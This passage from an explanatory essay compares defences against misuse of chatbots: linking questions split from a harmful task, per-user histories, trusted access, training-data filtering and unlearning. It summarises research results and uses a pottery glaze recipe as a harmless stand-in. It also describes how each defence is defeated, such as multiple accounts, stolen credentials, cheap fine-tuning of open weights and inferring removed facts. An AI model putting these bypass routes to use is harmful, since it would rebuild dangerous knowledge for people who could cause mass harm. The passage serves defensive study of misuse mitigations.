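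Liao and colleagues tested a defence of this kind. A small model searches a bank of past questions for ones that seem to serve the same aim as the new question, even if the wording and topic differ. A second model then reads the new question together with the five best matches and decides whether they point to a harmful task. The test used 1,102 questions from harmful tasks and 903 from harmless ones, all reworded to make matching harder:

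| Model that made the decision | Harmful questions caught | Harmless questions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 72.0% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 74.1% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 58.5% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.5% | 9.0% |

The matches made a large difference. When Llama saw only one, it caught 49.5% of the harmful questions instead of 76.5%.

Harmful questions are rare, so false alarms would far outnumber correct flags. Suppose one question in 10,000 belongs to a harmful task. Out of a million questions, Llama would catch about 76 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 90,000 harmless ones. Qwen3 14B would catch 58 or 59 and flag about 35,000 harmless ones. The harmless questions in the test, like the harmful ones, came from larger tasks that someone had split into parts, so the false-alarm rate could be lower in ordinary conversation.

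False alarms also build up as a person asks more questions. If they were independent, a student who asked 50 harmless questions would have a 99% chance of being flagged at least once with Llama, and about an 84% chance with Qwen3 14B. A single flag is therefore a poor reason to block anyone, and Liao and colleagues present the method as a way to decide what to examine more closely.

Finding the right matches may be harder in a dual-use domain than in this test. When the researchers hid the test questions among 50,000 real ones from chatbot users, the best search model's top match came from the same task 95.7% of the time. After they added five similar-looking questions from other tasks for every test question, that fell to 77.2%. With a further set of competing tasks in the bank, five search models found a correct top match for 51% to 62% of harmful questions, compared with 88% to 96% of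 harmless ones. Similar questions reduced accuracy much more than unrelated ones did, and a chatbot that many chemistry students use will receive plenty of similar questions.

The provider also has to decide whose questions to search. If it searches each account separately, it misses anyone who uses several. If it searches everybody's questions together, it may combine a restorer's question with a stranger's and suspect a plot that neither of them has, and it still misses questions put to another company.

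Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, instead kept a separate history for each user. Their system stored up to 30 of a user's most suspicious questions and had a language model judge them together. They measured how often a detector rated a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where guessing would score 50%. The larger of two models scored 71% when judging single questions and 86% when judging users. The smaller model, which they had trained for the job, improved only from 76% to 79%.

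The experiment assumed that each person asks all their questions from one stable account. Even so, false alarms rose considerably when harmful questions made up a small share of a user's history. Anyone who planned an attack over several months while using the same chatbot for ordinary work would have that kind of history without trying to hide anything.

Both methods require the provider to keep and search people's questions, which may describe a doctor's patients or an engineer's unreleased product. Every user loses some privacy, including the vast majority whom the system never flags.

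### Trusted access

Dwork and Naor pointed out that a database lacks the key that an encrypted message has. Trusted access is an attempt to supply one. The provider checks who someone is and why they need the information, then gives them fuller answers than it gives the public. The pottery could let a museum's conservator ask about single ingredients if the museum vouches for her, while a stranger gets only general advice on mending bowls. She and the rival can then get different answers to the same question, which none of the restrictions on accuracy allowed.

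Researchers already share some biology material only under controlled access. Brown and colleagues do this with test questions they wrote, which are harmful enough that models with strong safety training refuse to answer them.

A chatbot provider can use one model for everyone and relax its filters for verified users, but anyone else who gets past the filters can obtain the model's dangerous knowledge. The provider can instead run two models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of methods that make this cheaper by confining dangerous knowledge, during training, to a small set of the model's parameters. The developer can delete those parameters from the public version and keep them in a version for trusted users.

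*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested such a method on a model trained on Wikipedia, using all of biology as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. After the researchers deleted the biology parameters, the model took 350 steps of further training to relearn biology. A model trained on strictly filtered data also took 350 steps, and one trained on less strictly filtered data took 325. So a developer may be able to produce a public model with about as little dangerous knowledge as a filtered one, without training a second model from scratch.

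Checking identities also makes other restrictions work better. If each person can have only one account, a query budget limits how much each person can ask, and a history of suspicious questions can be linked to a particular person.

The pottery then has to worry about the check itself and the people who pass it. A rival might borrow or steal a conservator's account, or forge a letter from a museum. A genuine conservator might sell the answers, or pass them to a colleague without thinking. If each of 10,000 verified users had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 63%. With 100 users it would be 1%. These figures are invented, but they show why a scheme that works for a few laboratories may fail when it covers a whole profession. A verified user who gets exact counts can still reconstruct the recipe in about 101 questions, so the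 provider has reason to keep budgets and records for trusted users too.

Limiting who can ask harms people who have a good reason to ask but no institution behind them, such as a student at a small college or a retired chemist. It can also harm a doctor who has never applied for access and suddenly has a poisoned patient. A provider could reduce the harm by verifying whole professions in advance, but that would increase the number of insiders.

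### Deleting records and deleting knowledge

Filtering a language model's training data follows the same reasoning as deleting a random half of a database. The developer removes documents about the hazard so that the model is never trained on them.

Deleting knowledge is less attractive than deleting records. A hospital that deletes some patients' records can still estimate its totals from the patients who remain, so its users lose only some precision. But if half of a recipe is deleted, a restorer can't work it out from the other half, and so loses the answer.

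Also, if the patients are unrelated, the remaining records don't help anyone guess the deleted ones. But facts of chemistry are related, so an expert who never saw the recipe but knows which metals give which colours may work out that the glaze contains copper.

### How well filtering works

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed harmless stand-ins for knowledge about biological threats from the training data of general language models. It used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents and a trained classifier to select which of those to remove. According to Maiwald and colleagues, restoring the lost performance in a model with 6.9 billion parameters took up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens. Further training typically undoes unlearning within a few hundred steps.

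Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models of five sizes. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Filtering therefore mostly affected predictions about viral proteins, and the effect grew with model size.

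One family of viruses accounted for most of the damage, though, and for some other families the filtered model did almost as well as the unfiltered one. A provider that looked only at the average might overestimate how much knowledge it had removed.

Anyone who has a model's parameters can also put the knowledge back by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on chosen material. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that this costs $47 to $79 in computer time for the largest protein model and less than $100 for the language model in *Deep Ignorance*. Both estimates assume that the attacker has the skill and a suitable set of the removed material, which may be harder to get than the computer time.

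Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression in *DETER*. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and removed the fifth of the training text with the most medical content. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table shows results for models with about a billion parameters. Loss is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to the right answers, and the increases in loss are relative to a model trained on all the text.

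| Method | Increase in loss, medicine | Increase in loss, biology | Tokens of fine-tuning needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

Unlearning made the model appear to know the least about medicine, but undoing it took hardly more fine-tuning than undoing filtering alone. A test of a model's current answers can therefore be a poor guide to how hard the knowledge is to restore. Suppression took 20 times as much fine-tuning to undo as filtering, and it harmed the model's knowledge of biology less than unlearning did.

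Even twenty times as much fine-tuning takes only two million tokens, which is about twenty books, or 0.01% of the text these models trained on. When Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning well beyond that point, the suppressed model ended up no worse at medical questions than the model with token filtering.

These costs matter mainly for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. Someone who can only use a company's chatbot can't retrain the model unless the company sells retraining as a service. The filter still fails against that person if it missed something or if the model can infer what was filtered out. They can also paste in a document, and a filtered model may help them understand it.

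### Inferring what is missing

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a model can work out a fact that its training data only implies. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, without being shown the distances again or reasoning step by step. This didn't always work, especially with smaller models and more complicated patterns. The models in that study are more than two years old, so their failures are weak evidence about what current models can't infer.

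Research on unlearning has found the same weakness. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) proposes judging an unlearning method by whether the remaining facts still imply the removed one, not just by whether the model can recall it. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that supposedly removed facts leaked through other lines of reasoning and were often easy to recover, sometimes more easily with a multi-step question than with a direct one.

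Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, illustrate the problem with the Harry Potter novels. A model may no longer retain the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, but it can infer this if it retains the fact that both are children of Arthur and Molly. Their method searches for chains of facts that lead to the forbidden one, then breaks every chain by removing a fact from it. One fact per chain is enough because the strength of the inference is limited by the fact in which the model has the least confidence.

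Suppose the forbidden fact is that the blue glaze contains copper, and the search finds two chains. The numbers are the model's confidence in each fact:

- The blue glaze turns red in a kiln starved of oxygen (0.6), and a blue that does this gets its colour from copper (0.9).
- The pottery's green glaze contains copper (0.5), and the blue and green glazes use the same metal (0.8).

The method removes whichever set of facts has the lowest total confidence among those that would break every chain. Here it removes the facts with confidence 0.6 and 0.5, for a total of 1.1, and keeps the general chemistry. Wang and colleagues report that this made facts much harder to infer than removing the target alone, and did less damage to the rest of the model's knowledge than removing every fact in every chain. The search took about 80 seconds per forbidden fact.

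But it can break only chains that it finds and that lie entirely within the model. Suppose a rival fires a chip of the blue glaze himself, sees it turn red and asks the model what that means. The model still contains the general chemistry, so it answers that the colour comes from copper. To prevent that, the developer would also have to remove this general fact, which every student of ceramics needs.

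Filtering faces the same trade-off. A model that knows enough chemistry and reasons well enough may rebuild a missing fact from ordinary ones, using the same abilities that make it useful for other work. Removing enough of a subject to prevent this would also remove much of what the students want to learn. Filtering is therefore best suited to knowledge that is hard to derive, such as the result of a long series of experiments, and that few people need for harmless work.

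### Choosing between the restrictions

The developer of an open-weight model can't count anyone's questions, link them or check who is asking. Once the parameters are public, removing knowledge is the only one of these protections left, and someone with the right data may be able to reverse the removal for less than $100. Removal alone is therefore a weak defence when the knowledge could help someone kill many people.

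A company that runs its own model has better options. The most promising is to keep a short list of the most dangerous knowledge out of the public model and give verified professionals a separate one, with budgets and records for its users. Students would still get accurate answers about nearly all of the subject. The company could then link questions to detect anyone trying to rebuild what the public model lacks, as long as people review the alerts before anyone loses access. This arrangement is worthwhile only if the list is short, because each addition means that more ordinary users have to apply for access.

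The table compares these restrictions with the ones that make answers vaguer or refuse some of them.

| Restriction | What it limits | Who bears the cost | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random error in each answer | Accuracy | Anyone who needs an exact figure | Averaging many answers |
| One altered version for everyone | Truth of the answers | Anyone who relies on a false statement | Checking other sources |
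| Refusing at random | Number of answers | People with a single question | Persistence |
| Refusing by topic | Range of questions | Professionals whose work overlaps with the hazard | Inference from related topics |
| General answers only | Detail | People who need working instructions | Hints that are vague but informative |
| Query budget | Answers per account | Heavy users, and nearly everyone if the secret is short | Several accounts or shared answers |
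| Linking questions | How much someone can ask unnoticed | Users flagged by mistake, and everyone's privacy | Gaps between accounts and companies, and similar harmless questions |
| Trusted access | Who gets full answers | People without an institution to vouch for them | Insiders and stolen accounts |
| Filtering training data | What the model learns | Specialists in the removed subject | Inference from what remains, or retraining if the parameters are public |
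| Unlearning | What the model can recall | Specialists in the removed subject and its neighbours | The same as for filtering, usually with less retraining |
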